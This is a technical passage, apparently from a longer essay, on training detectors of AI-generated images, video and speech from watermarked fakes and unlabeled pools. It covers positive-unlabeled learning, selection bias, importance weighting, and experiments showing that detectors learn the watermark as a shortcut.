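All of these formulas contain π, which the builder has to know or estimate. Kiryo and colleagues tested values of π up to 20% too low or too high. On the digits, underestimating π hurt accuracy more than overestimating it. On CIFAR-10, a value 20% too high gave the best result, probably because a larger π makes the floor take effect more often. These results favor guessing high when in doubt, but they cover only small errors, and estimates of how much of a social network's content is synthetic could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

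Estimating π from the data is difficult because more than one value can fit. In the running example, 1,000 files are marked and another 1,000 unmarked files look just like them. If the unmarked files are fakes, π is 20% and c is 50%. If they are genuine photographs that happen to look exactly like the generator's output, π is 10% and c is 100%. The data would be the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart without a further assumption.

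The usual assumption is that some kind of input is purely synthetic. Bekker and Davis order the versions of this assumption from strongest to weakest. The strongest is that the two classes never overlap. A weaker one requires only some region of inputs that contains no genuine files, such as videos in which a speaker's teeth merge from frame to frame. If the pool contains 300 such files and 150 of them are marked, then c, the fraction of fakes that are marked, is 0.5 in that region. Under SCAR, which assumes that every fake is equally likely to be marked, the same c applies everywhere, so the 1,000 marked files imply 2,000 fakes. The weakest version, called irreducibility, is that the genuine distribution is not a mixture that contains the synthetic distribution, which rules out the explanation involving lookalike photographs.

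Garg and colleagues use a classifier to find the region. They train it to separate marked from unlabeled files, score held-out files of both kinds, and compare the shares that score above a high threshold. If 30% of the marked files and 6% of the pool score above it, and no genuine file does, then π is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2. A very high threshold leaves too few files for a reliable ratio, while a low one lets in genuine files, so they pick the threshold that gives the lowest upper confidence limit on the ratio. If 1% of the genuine files in the example also scored above the threshold, the estimate would rise to 0.227. Genuine files above the threshold therefore raise the estimate of π, which is the less harmful direction of error in Kiryo and colleagues' tests.

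### Estimating and training in turn

A better classifier gives a purer region at the top, and a better estimate of π helps to train a better classifier. Garg and colleagues combine the two in an algorithm they call (TED)^n, for "transform, estimate, discard", repeated many times:

1. Train a classifier on marked against unlabeled files for a while. In the experiments this lasted 100 passes through the data. Without this warm-up the first estimates of π are often close to 1, and the algorithm would throw away the whole pool.
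2. Estimate π from the held-out files as above.
3. Rank the unlabeled training files by score and set aside the top share, equal to the estimate of π, as probable fakes.
4. Train for one pass on the marked files against the remaining unlabeled files, treated as genuine, and return to step 2.

In the running example, the algorithm could work on the 9,000 unmarked files alone. Once its estimate reached 11%, it would set aside about 1,000 of them in each round, and which files it set aside could change as the classifier improved.

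Bekker and Davis describe an older way to sift the pool. The builder hides some labeled positives in the unlabeled pile as "spies", trains a classifier, and accepts only the files that score below every spy as reliable negatives. (TED)^n instead uses the estimate of π to set how many files to remove.

The table gives some of Garg and colleagues' results. Half of the unlabeled examples were positives in every test, so an error of 0.192 in π means an estimate of about 0.31 or 0.69. The first task was to tell five of CIFAR-10's ten kinds of object from the other five. IMDb is a set of film reviews, which the classifier had to sort into favourable and unfavourable.

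| Task and model | Error in π, Elkan–Noto | Error in π, (TED)^n | Accuracy, non-negative risk given the true π | Accuracy, (TED)^n not given π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five kinds against five, image network | 0.192 | 0.026 | 77.2% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats, image network | 0.226 | 0.078 | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, five kinds against five, simple network | 0.372 | 0.225 | 63.1% | 64.2% |
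| IMDb reviews, language model | 0.12 | 0.008 | 86.2% | 87.6% |

(TED)^n did better than the non-negative method in each of these tests, although it had less information. But as the third row shows, a simple network that classifies poorly cannot isolate a pure region, so its estimate of π is far off. Errors also matter more when fakes are rare. An error of 0.026 is minor when π is 0.5, but it would be larger than π itself if only 2% of a pool were synthetic.

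Wang and colleagues later tested 17 PU algorithms under the same conditions and found that none was best overall, though some of the early, simple ones did well. The training step from (TED)^n and the corrected non-negative method both reached 85.5% on one CIFAR-10 task, while on a set of larger photographs the (TED)^n step reached 78.8% and the non-negative method 76.5%. Wang and colleagues also found that many papers had chosen their settings using labeled negatives. A builder who has only marked fakes and an unlabeled pool can't do that, so published accuracies probably overstate what that builder would get.

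### What PU learning has done for detectors so far

The best-documented use of positive-unlabeled learning in detection is for text. In *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023), which predates most current language models, Tian, Chen and colleagues wanted to detect short AI texts such as single sentences. Some of these are identical in style to human writing, so they treated human text as the labeled class and short AI texts as partly unlabeled. They added a version of the non-negative risk to ordinary training, with a prior that fell as texts got shorter. They also deleted random sentences from the training texts to give the detector practice on short ones.

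On single sentences from a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, the combination raised the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, from 58.6 to 85.3. Most of the gain came from deleting sentences, which alone raised the score to 82.8. The PU term alone lowered it to 45.3, although scores varied by around ten points between runs. On a set of tweets, where the team deleted no sentences, the PU term raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.4%. So the PU term seems to have helped a little, and only when the training data contained enough short texts. The experiment also provides little evidence about marks, because the team knew the true origin of every text and kept the ordinary labels in the training.

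*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) also used genuine images as the labeled class, and tested how well PU methods found altered or generated images in an unlabeled pool. It measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen image of one class above a randomly chosen image of the other, so guessing gives 50%. The best standard PU method reached 96.7% on images that differed strongly from the labeled photographs, such as sketches and artificially corrupted pictures, but 84.5% on close matches. The close matches combined AI-generated versions of familiar photo categories with a second set of real photographs, so the 84.5% doesn't measure fake detection alone.

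The drop fits the theory that, with two equally common classes, the lowest error any classifier can achieve is half of (1 − d), where d measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. Gabetni and colleagues' method starts from the unlabeled images least like the labeled photographs, then adds images to both classes step by step by looking at each image's nearest neighbours. It reached 97.9% on the close matches, which suggests that the choice of method matters most when fakes are good. The share of altered or generated images in the pool also matters. When it fell from 50% to 5%, the standard method's average score across all the test sets dropped from 90.6% to 71.0%, and the new method's dropped from 98.2% to 91.6%.

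Other work uses unlabeled media but is not strictly PU learning. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data from Unknown Sources via Dual-Path Guidance* (2025) trains a detector of deepfaked faces partly on unlabeled images from social networks. *Towards Open-world Generalized Deepfake Detection* (2025) starts with a small set of labeled real and fake images and a much larger unlabeled set, and requires that no fakes appear in both. That requirement is incompatible with the assumption behind all the methods above, and it is closer to the situation of someone who collects marked fakes, since a generator that never marks its output contributes only to the unlabeled set.

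### The assumption underneath

Dividing by c, subtracting the marked files' share of the alarms, and estimating π from a pure region all assume that the marked fakes are a random sample of all fakes. This assumption, SCAR, can hold for real marks. For example, if all fakes came from one company that watermarked every image, and platforms' processing destroyed half of the watermarks regardless of what the image showed, the unmarked half would look like the marked half, and PU learning could find it.

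Elkan and Noto's protein databases were incomplete because curators had not yet found every entry, and even those entries were only approximately missing at random. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) states that most positive and unlabeled data suffers from selection bias, for instance because the labeled examples were the easiest to obtain. Newer work, such as *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, replaces SCAR with weaker assumptions about how labels arise. Whether a synthetic media file can get a label at all depends first on which generator made it.

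## What goes wrong when marked fakes differ from unmarked ones?

If some generators mark their output and others never do, the marked fakes are not a random sample of all fakes, and positive-unlabeled learning can fail without any sign of trouble. In the earlier pool of 10,000 files, 2,000 were fakes and 1,000 of those had readable marks. Suppose two generators made the fakes. Generator A made 1,200 and marked them all, though 200 later lost their marks. Generator B made 800 and marked none. To make the task as easy as possible, suppose also that A's images, B's images and genuine photographs look so different that a good classifier could separate the three groups perfectly.

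| Source | Files | Readable marks | Score for "marked" | Score divided by estimated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Generator B | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classifier that learns to tell marked files from unmarked ones gives each of A's files a score of 1,000/1,200, or 0.83, and every other file a score of 0. Elkan and Noto's method estimates c by averaging the scores of held-out marked files, which gives 0.83 instead of the true value of 0.5. Dividing 1,000 marks by 0.83 gives 1,200 fakes, so the method estimates π at 12% instead of 20% and treats all of B's files as genuine.

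The builder would have no reason to suspect this, because the detector flags every held-out marked file and, with π at 12%, the risk formula from Kiryo and colleagues gives an estimated error of exactly zero. Yet the detector catches only 200 of the 1,000 unmarked fakes (20%), all of them from A. Together with a mark reader, it finds 60% of all fakes.

The method would fail even with the true value of π. With π at 20%, a detector that flags only A's files has an estimated risk of −0.08, so training pushes it to flag 800 more files. Flagging any 800 would bring the estimate back to zero, whether they were B's fakes or genuine camera recordings.

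### Two explanations for the same data

A second pool could have A as its only generator. The other 8,800 files would be genuine, but 800 of them would come from a phone whose software gives photographs exactly the look that B's images have in the original pool. The two pools would then contain the same files with the same marks. An algorithm that receives only the files and the marks must give the same answer for both, so it cannot be right about the 800 files in both pools. More data would not help, because larger samples from the two pools would also match.

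The algebra shows what is missing. Write e(x) for the probability that a synthetic file with content x carries a readable mark. Then

P(marked | x) = e(x) × P(synthetic | x).

The data determine the left-hand side, but not the two factors on the right. For a file that looks like B's, the left-hand side is 0, which could mean that the file is synthetic and its generator never marks (0 × 1) or that the file is genuine (e(x) × 0). As Bekker and colleagues point out, if e(x) can take any value for any file, we can't tell a low e(x) from a low chance of being synthetic. The data in the table fit every class prior from 10% (only the marked files are fake) to 100% (every file is fake).

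Under SCAR, a region of purely synthetic inputs resolves this kind of ambiguity. Such a region exists here, since everything that looks like A's output is synthetic. Even the strongest assumption on Bekker and Davis's list holds, because the two classes never overlap. But these assumptions only help to measure c among A's files, and the mistake comes from applying that value to B's files.

### When every generator marks something

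The damage can be repaired if B marks some of its output. Suppose A and B make 1,000 fakes each, and 90% of A's files and 10% of B's carry readable marks. The builder again has 1,000 marked files, 900 from A and 100 from B. It would still be a mistake to assume SCAR. Held-out marked files have an average score of 0.82, which implies about 1,220 fakes instead of 2,000. A file from B gets a corrected score of 0.1/0.82, or 0.12, so the detector would call it genuine.

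However, if the builder knows the two marking rates, each marked file can stand in for the unmarked files like it. A marked file from A represents 1/0.9 files and one from B represents 1/0.1, so the total is

900/0.9 + 100/0.1 = 2,000.

Bekker and colleagues use the same idea in training. Each marked file counts as 1/e synthetic examples and 1 − 1/e genuine examples, a negative number. A marked file from B counts as ten synthetic examples and minus nine genuine ones. The minus nine cancels out the nine unmarked files from B that training would otherwise treat as genuine. Bekker and colleagues prove that the resulting error estimate is correct on average if the marking probabilities are correct.

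The estimate is much noisier than one from a random sample. By chance, the number of marked files from B would typically differ from 100 by nine or ten. Each marked file represents ten fakes, so the estimated total would be off by about 95, while chance variation in A's marks would add an error of only about 10. If B marked 1% of its output, each of its ten or so marked files would represent 100 fakes, and the typical error would be over 300. *PUe* (2026) normalises the weights, which limits how much a few very large ones can distort training.

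Mistakes about e matter too. B's output would seem to be 500 files if the builder thought B marked 20% of them, and 2,000 if the builder thought it marked 5%. Guessing half the true rate therefore causes twice the error of guessing double it. Bekker and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a general formula in which the bias for each synthetic file is proportional to 1 − e/ê, where ê is the estimate of e.

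When some classifier can separate the classes perfectly, a simpler rule may work without e or π. Among the classifiers that flag every marked file, the builder picks the one that flags the fewest files in the pool. In the 90% and 10% case, this rule should detect fakes from both generators, since a classifier that flags B's marked files but not its unmarked ones would have to memorise the marked ones. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) show in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* that the number of marked files a builder needs grows in proportion to 1/r, where r is a kind of fake's share of the marked files divided by its share of all fakes. B's files are 10% of the marked files and 50% of the fakes, so r is 0.2 and the builder needs about five times as many marked files as under SCAR. If B never marks anything, r is 0, and no number of marked files is enough.

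### Where the marking probabilities could come from

A company may know how often its own marks survive, but anyone else has to estimate e(x) from the files, which requires an assumption about how files come to be marked.

Bekker and colleagues assume that e depends on only some of the attributes that the detector uses. For example, suppose that heavy compression destroys most watermarks and light compression destroys few, regardless of what the picture shows. A builder could then sort files by compression level. Within each group every fake has the same chance of keeping its mark, so SCAR holds there and the usual methods work. Because groups multiply quickly with the number of attributes, Bekker and colleagues prefer to fit two models at once. One estimates f, the probability that a file is synthetic, and the other estimates e. The algorithm uses both to work out how likely each unmarked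 file is to be synthetic,

f(1 − e) / (1 − fe),

then refits the two models to those probabilities and repeats until the estimates settle. The formula matches Elkan and Noto's for unmarked files when e is the same for every fake. In their experiments this gave better classifiers than assuming SCAR when the labels were biased.

The assumption is reasonable for marks that get lost in transit, but not for marks that a generator never added, because the features that show which generator made a file are often the same ones that show it is synthetic. In the A and B example, e depends on the same features the detector uses.

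Another option is to assume a formula for f and e. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) assume that both are logistic functions, which turn a weighted sum of a file's features into a probability. They prove that the data determine both functions if their weights differ. But a logistic function never reaches 0, so the model can't represent a generator that marks nothing.

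Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, make the weaker assumption that the more likely an item is to be positive, the more likely it is to have a label. The score for "marked" then ranks files correctly by how likely they are to be synthetic, but it does not give that probability. A builder who knows π can flag the top fraction π of the list. This assumption fits medical records, where patients with obvious symptoms are more likely to get a diagnosis. It would also fit a collection of fakes that people had spotted by eye.

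The assumption that files more likely to be synthetic are also more likely to be marked fits poorly here, because marking depends on who made a file and not on how fake it looks. Suppose a picture has a 60% chance of being synthetic and its style is typical of generator B, which marks 10% of its files. Its chance of being marked is 6%. Another picture has only a 10% chance of being synthetic, but its style is typical of generator A, which marks 90% of its files, so its chance of being marked is 9%. Ranking by the chance of being marked therefore puts the probable photograph above the probable fake. If large companies make the most realistic images and also mark them most often, the true order could even be close to the reverse of the assumed one.

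### Learning what genuine media look like

A builder can assume something about the genuine files instead of the marks. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) shows that the labeled positives can then differ in any way from the ones the classifier has to find, even if the two sets don't overlap.

Their method requires two unlabeled pools. Suppose the first dates from before B existed and contains 1,200 of A's fakes and 8,800 genuine files, while the second is the pool in the table. The builder first trains a classifier on the marked files and the first pool. PU learning works here because A made all the fakes. The classifier weights each file in the first pool by its estimated probability of being genuine, and the weighted pool serves as a sample of genuine media. The builder then trains the final detector on that sample against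 the second pool. B's 800 files don't resemble anything in the genuine sample, so the detector can learn to flag them without any marked examples from B.

The method assumes that genuine media are the same in both pools, that the marked files are typical of the fakes in the first pool, and that the builder knows both class priors. With only the pool in the table, it fails at the first step, because B's files would end up in the genuine sample. Hammoudeh and Lowd give legitimate email as one example of a class that hardly changes, even as spammers keep changing their methods. Photographs are a less convincing example, since phone makers keep changing how their cameras process pictures. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that if both classes can change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more data or further assumptions. *AUC Maximization under Positive Distribution Shift*, by Kumagai, Iwata and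 colleagues, also assumes that the genuine class stays the same while the positives change.

A builder with verified genuine files can skip the first pool. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes the rule for AI-written text, which is to choose, among the classifiers that accept all the verified human text, the one that accepts as little as possible of an unlabeled mixture. In the A and B example, that detector would accept the 8,000 photographs and flag all 2,000 fakes, and the builder would not need to know π. The rule requires that some classifier can separate the two classes and that the verified files are a fair sample of the genuine ones in the pool. If they included no pictures from the phone with the peculiar look, the detector would flag that phone's photographs as fakes. The 800 files are still uncertain, but the builder can now resolve the uncertainty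 by collecting genuine examples, which requires no help from B.

### Weighting by how common each input is

Many builders have verified photographs as well as marked fakes, and may see the problem as one of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes between training and use while the correct label for each input stays the same. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed weighting each training example by

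w(x) = (how common x is in use) / (how common x is in training).

If B made 10% of the fakes in the training set but makes 50% of those in use, each of B's images gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of A's gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weights have the same nine-to-one ratio as the inverse marking probabilities above.

*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) proves that weighting can correct for uneven selection under two conditions. Every kind of example must have some chance of selection, and that chance must depend only on the example's features. Weighting each selected example by the overall selection rate divided by its own chance of selection then gives the correct expected error for any classifier. If genuine and fake examples never overlap, the features determine the label, so marks meet the second condition automatically. If they do overlap,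 marks violate it, because a genuine photograph that looks just like a marked fake never carries a generator's mark.

Some learners can overcome uneven selection with more data, without weighting the examples, if every kind of example has a chance of selection. Zadrozny tested this on a standard set of census records by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people. Logistic regression, which models the probability of the label directly, did slightly worse than it would have with randomly selected data, but the gap shrank as the training set grew. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent, made more errors as the biased training set grew.

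Modern detectors are deep neural networks, and importance weights have little lasting effect on them. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights changed what networks learned early in training, but that the effect faded as the networks learned to separate the training classes. Some common training techniques, such as penalizing large parameters, partly restored it. A smaller study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same early effect on photographs from CIFAR-10. A network that already classifies the marked images from both A and B correctly has few errors left for the weights to magnify.

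Weighting fails altogether when B marks nothing, because B's images then never appear in the training data. Their weight would be 0.4 divided by 0, which is undefined. Software would not report an error, because it calculates weights only for the examples it has, and none come from B.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that in this situation the weighted risk is lower than the true risk for every classifier, because the sum leaves out a positive term. In the A and B example, a detector that flags only A's files has an estimated error of 0 and a true error of 8%.

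Fang and colleagues illustrate the problem with red and blue points in a grid of four squares. The training points lie only in the two left-hand squares, while the test points lie in all four. Weighting gave a good classifier with one arrangement of the colours and failed completely with another. Neither classifier trained on any points from the right-hand side, so the result depended on how the colours were arranged there. A detector trained on A might likewise generalise to B, but nobody could tell from the training data whether it would.

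Their solution is to add labeled test examples from outside the training support to the training set. For a detector, these would be labeled images from B. *Importance-weighted Positive-unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation* also needs a few labeled positives from the new distribution. A builder can't easily find out whether such labels are needed. Statistical tests can show that the training data differ from the files in use, but Fang and colleagues note that these tests are not good at showing whether the support differs.

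### Heckman's correction

Economists dealt with a related problem much earlier. Researchers observe wages only for people who work, and people who expect low pay may be less likely to work. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treated this as a regression with a missing variable. He first estimated that variable, then added it to the regression.

The first stage uses information about both workers and non-workers to estimate each person's chance of working. The researcher then calculates a correction term for each worker, which is larger for people who were unlikely to work. The second stage adds this term to the ordinary wage regression as an explanatory variable. If hidden reasons for working are linked to hidden reasons for earning more or less, the correction term accounts for the link.

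Unlike weighting, this correction allows selection to depend on things the researcher cannot see. But it assumes that the unseen influences on working and on wages follow a joint normal distribution, and to be reliable it also needs a variable that affects whether people work but not what they earn. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) cites a simulation in which Heckman-type methods without a valid variable like this did worse than plain regression on the biased sample.

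When a company switches on its watermark, pictures from the same model look the same the day before and the day after, but only the later ones carry a mark. The date therefore affects whether a picture is marked without affecting the picture itself. Comparing pictures from before and after that date helps to estimate how the company's marked and unmarked files differ, but it gives no information about a company that has never added marks.

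Heckman's method is also for linear regression, and *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) explains that it is difficult to carry over to classification. Its second stage needs an outcome that varies, as workers' wages do, but every marked file is synthetic. A builder would need labeled genuine files and a model of how they were selected.

A recent adaptation of Heckman's selection model could suit a builder who has labeled files from many sources. *Domain Generalization via Heckman-type Selection Models* treats each source as a non-random sample from one population and estimates the chance that an example is selected into each one. A builder could treat each generator as a source, but would then have to assume that generators that never mark their output draw on the same population as those that do.

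### What separability does and does not guarantee

However a builder trains a detector, the distance between the two classes still limits how accurate it can be. Ren and colleagues state this limit in terms of balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of genuine files that the detector correctly leaves alone. For any detector,

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2.

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the share of all fakes and the share of all genuine files that any one set of files contains. If some set contains 70% of all fakes and 10% of all genuine files, and no other set has a bigger gap, TV is 0.6.

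Recall minus the false positive rate is the share of fakes that the detector flags minus the share of genuine files that it flags. TV is the largest such difference for any set of files, so this one cannot exceed TV. Balanced accuracy is half of (1 + recall − false positive rate), so it cannot exceed (1 + TV)/2. With TV at 0.6, balanced accuracy cannot exceed 80%, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine files can catch at most 61% of fakes.

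How well a detector can catch unmarked fakes depends on the distance between those fakes and genuine media. A detector could tell generator A's marked images from photographs almost perfectly, while generator B's unmarked images were so realistic that the best possible accuracy on them was close to 50%, the same as guessing. A builder can't infer that limit from the accuracy measured on marked files.

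If B's images are easy to tell from photographs, TV is 1 and the bound places no limit on detection. But the bound only describes how well the best possible detector could do. Ren and colleagues point out that many classifiers may separate genuine media perfectly from the known fakes, but only some of them also separate it from new ones.

Suppose that A's images have a faint grid pattern and unusually smooth noise, B's have only the smooth noise, and photographs have neither. A detector that looks for the grid and one that looks for the smooth noise would both score 100% on A's images and photographs, so training on those files gives no reason to prefer either one. But only the noise detector would catch B's images. Research on text shows that detectors can also fail in practice to learn a boundary that would work. Ren and colleagues could separate human from AI writing almost perfectly when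 the training data matched the test data, but detectors trained on older models often missed text from newer ones.

### Do generators leave the same traces?

Detector builders can reasonably reply that a detector trained on A's images may recognise B's if both carry the same trace. Shared traces are plausible because many generators enlarge a small image in similar ways, train on similar collections of photographs, or start as copies of the same few open models.

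Whether B's files lie outside the support depends on how we describe a file. Pixel by pixel, almost every new picture is unlike the training examples, including the next one A makes. But if the description records only whether a picture has a certain trace, A's and B's files may have identical descriptions. In the original example, all 2,000 fakes would have the trace and 1,000 of them would be marked. Then c would be 0.5, π would be 20%, SCAR would hold, and all the methods that failed would work.

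For a detector trained on generator A's marked fakes to catch generator B's unmarked ones, B must leave the same trace about as strongly as A does. Genuine photographs must lack that trace, even after a phone's software has sharpened them and a platform has compressed them. The trace must also survive the same processing in B's files, and the detector must rely on it rather than on one that only A leaves.

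Training on marked against unmarked files makes this last condition harder to meet. A classifier that used only the shared trace would score all 2,000 fakes at 0.5. One that could also tell A from B would score A's files at 0.83 and B's at 0, which fits the marks better, so training favours the classifier that treats B's images like photographs. Training on marked fakes against verified photographs avoids this because none of B's files are among the genuine examples. The classifier might still learn a trace that only A leaves instead of the shared one, but using the shared trace would no longer fit the training data worse.

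Training on marked files from more companies should help a detector catch unmarked fakes. If ten generators supply equal shares of the marked files, a trace that only one of them leaves appears in a tenth of the examples, while a trace they all leave appears in every example. However, a large network can learn ten separate traces instead, so variety makes it more likely to learn the shared trace but doesn't guarantee it.

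The reply is most convincing for private fine-tunes of models that also run in apps that add marks, because the fine-tune probably keeps most of the original model's traces, and weakest for a generator that works in a new way. A builder can test some of this by leaving one compliant generator out of training and checking whether the detector recognises its output. But success would only show that compliant generators share traces with one another, and those traces may include the watermark itself. Several companies use SynthID, so the most consistent trace in marked files could be one that B's files never carry.

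## Does the detector learn the mark instead of the fake?

A detector that learns to find the watermark and little else relies on what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the builder wants the detector to recognise.

Image classifiers were relying on watermarks before anyone used them to mark AI output. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of labeled photographs, 15–20% of the horse pictures carried a watermark, and classifiers learned to treat it as a sign of a horse. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) re-created the problem by adding watermarks to 10% of the horses in a set of horse and zebra pictures. In one example, changing only the watermarked patch switched the classifier's answer from horse to zebra. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*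 (2021) describes how to cause the problem on purpose by blending a different visible mark into each class of picture. If the mark is prominent, a network can reach high accuracy without learning more reliable features.

An invisible watermark on synthetic media suits this role even better. It appears in every marked example and in no genuine one. Its designers made it easy for a neural network to find and able to survive compression and cropping, which builders apply in training to remove fragile cues. People can't see or hear it, so a builder who looks through the files won't notice it.

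The best possible score is s(x) = m(x) / (m(x) + g(x)). If the detector can pick up the watermark, every watermarked file scores 1 whatever it shows, because no genuine training file has the watermark and g(x) is therefore 0. For an unmarked fake, m(x) is 0, so the fake scores 0 if it resembles genuine files. If it resembles nothing in the training set, the formula gives 0/0, and the score depends on how the network extrapolates. The watermark alone can also bring the training error close to zero, which leaves little training signal for learning fainter traces of synthesis.

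### Two speech detectors that differ only in the watermark

Müller and Debus (2026) tested this on speech in *The Watermark Shortcut*. They trained two copies of a detector called AASIST, with identical settings, on ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of genuine and synthetic speech. The control used the original clips. For the other copy, they added an inaudible watermark called PerTh to every synthetic training clip and left the genuine speech unmarked. PerTh comes from Resemble AI, whose open-source speech generator Chatterbox adds it to every clip by default. Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI.

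The pair then ran both detectors on 71,237 test clips, with the watermark on one class, on both, or on neither. They trimmed the silence at the start and end of each clip, because the length of that silence alone can predict the label with up to 85% accuracy. Trimming raises the error rates above those usually published for this collection, but it affects both detectors. The table gives equal error rates (EERs), averaged over three training runs.

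| Test clips | Watermark on | Control | Trained on watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | nothing | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | genuine speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | both | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | nothing | 14.3% | 23.0% |
| In-the-Wild | nothing | 18.7% | 27.4% |

A builder whose labeled fakes all carry marks can run only the test in the first row. On that test, the detector trained on watermarked fakes looks far better than the control, with an EER of 0.7% against 10.7%.

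On fakes without the watermark, this detector's EER is 31.2%, more than twice the control's. That is still better than guessing, so the detector did learn something about synthetic speech besides the watermark. At the standard threshold of 0.5, it misses 80% of these fakes, while the control misses 37%. If half of all synthetic speech carried a readable watermark, the control and a watermark reader together would catch about 82% of it (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.63), compared with 60% for this detector and a watermark reader.

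An EER of 74.6% is worse than guessing, so the detector usually scores watermarked genuine speech as more likely to be fake than unmarked fakes. It flagged 58% of the watermarked genuine recordings, compared with 0.3% for the control. The fourth row looks milder only because the detector still catches the watermarked fakes, and its false positive rate is also 58%.

The last two rows are the most relevant to generators that never add watermarks. They cover two collections that neither detector had trained on, a later ASVspoof set and a set of deepfakes found online. None of the fakes in either set were watermarked, yet the detector trained on watermarked fakes did about 9 points worse than the other detector on both.

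Müller and Debus repeated the experiment with two other detector designs, nes2net and TCM-ADD. When trained on watermarked fakes, the detectors had EERs of 0.3% and 0.5% on test fakes that were also watermarked. The EERs rose to 20.2% and 21.9% without the watermark, and to 80.3% and 67.0% when the watermark was on genuine speech instead. The controls stayed between 5.4% and 10.8% throughout.

A watermark can also cause a detector to make errors by altering the sound, whatever the detector learned in training. The controls show that this effect was small for PerTh, but it can be large. Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking*, took seven detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 and added a different watermark, WavMark, to the test recordings. On one ASVspoof 2021 set, the EERs of the three best detectors rose from 2–3% to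 about 30%. On In-the-Wild, the EERs of the same three rose by less than one percentage point. Yong and colleagues suggest that detectors can rely on subtle patterns in clean, uniform recordings, and that the watermark disturbs those patterns.

### A commercial detector with the same fault

To test whether products have the problem, Müller and Debus built a collection called WASP. They generated speech with six open systems, switched off the systems' own watermarks, and added genuine recordings in English, German, French and Mandarin. They made copies of every clip with each of four watermarks and with all four together, so any difference in a detector's score between two copies of a clip must come from the watermark.

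They sent the English clips to a commercial detector through its public interface. The table shows the detector's results on genuine speech, with 100 clips per row. Scores run from 0% (certainly real) to 100% (certainly fake).

| Watermark on genuine speech | Clips wrongly flagged | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4% | 7.8% |
| PerTh | 13% | 19.3% |
| SilentCipher | 10% | 13.1% |
| all four | 8% | 15.9% |
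| AudioSeal | 7% | 13.0% |
| WavMark | 0% | 4.3% |

The vendor confirmed that the PerTh result came from its training data, which included a lot of speech from Chatterbox and two other generators that add PerTh by default. Müller and Debus think other watermarked speech in the training data explains the smaller rises for SilentCipher and AudioSeal, but nobody has confirmed this. With 100 clips, a rise from 4% to 7% is three recordings and could be chance.

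This detector flagged nearly all the synthetic clips, with an average score near 99%, whether or not they had a watermark. But the detector that Müller and Debus trained themselves had missed 80% of the fakes without a watermark.

The most likely explanation for the contrast is the mix of fakes in training. In the ASVspoof experiment, every training fake had the watermark, so its presence and its absence both predicted the label perfectly. The vendor trained on a much larger collection, which presumably included many fakes without PerTh. The detector would have had to learn traces of synthesis to catch those, because the absence of a watermark no longer meant that a clip was genuine. But if no genuine speech in the collection had the watermark, its presence still always meant that a clip was fake, and the false alarms would remain.

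If this is right, a larger training set helps only when it is also more varied, because a detector would learn the same shortcut from a million more fakes with the same watermark. A laboratory that uses a mark reader to identify its fakes is in the same position as the small detector, since every fake it collects has a mark.

The comparison was not controlled, and the two detectors may differ in much besides their data. The vendor had also trained its detector on Chatterbox speech, so catching unmarked Chatterbox clips doesn't show how well it would detect speech from an unfamiliar generator.

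More varied training data also doesn't stop watermarks from causing errors simply by altering the sound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures*, trained a detector on four speech collections instead of one, which cut its EER on In-the-Wild from 7.3% to 3.2%. Watermarking three quarters of the test clips, both genuine and synthetic, still raised it to 4.1%.

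### What is known for images and video

For video, the evidence concerns visible marks, such as the logo on videos from OpenAI's Sora 2. For *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) collected 3,000 genuine videos and 3,500 from five generators. They trained or fine-tuned detectors on unmarked genuine videos and generated videos with their original marks, then tested ten detectors on versions with the marks changed.

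All ten detectors caught fewer generated videos after the visible marks were removed, with drops of 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. When genuine videos carried a copied mark, nine of the ten wrongly flagged more of them, though one of those increases was small enough to be chance. Editing a patch of the same size elsewhere in the frame lowered detection by at most 2 points, so damage from the editing explains only a small part of the drop. The drop was 11 to 14 points for Sora 2, whose mark is the most prominent, and roughly 3 to 6 for Pika and Open-Sora 2.

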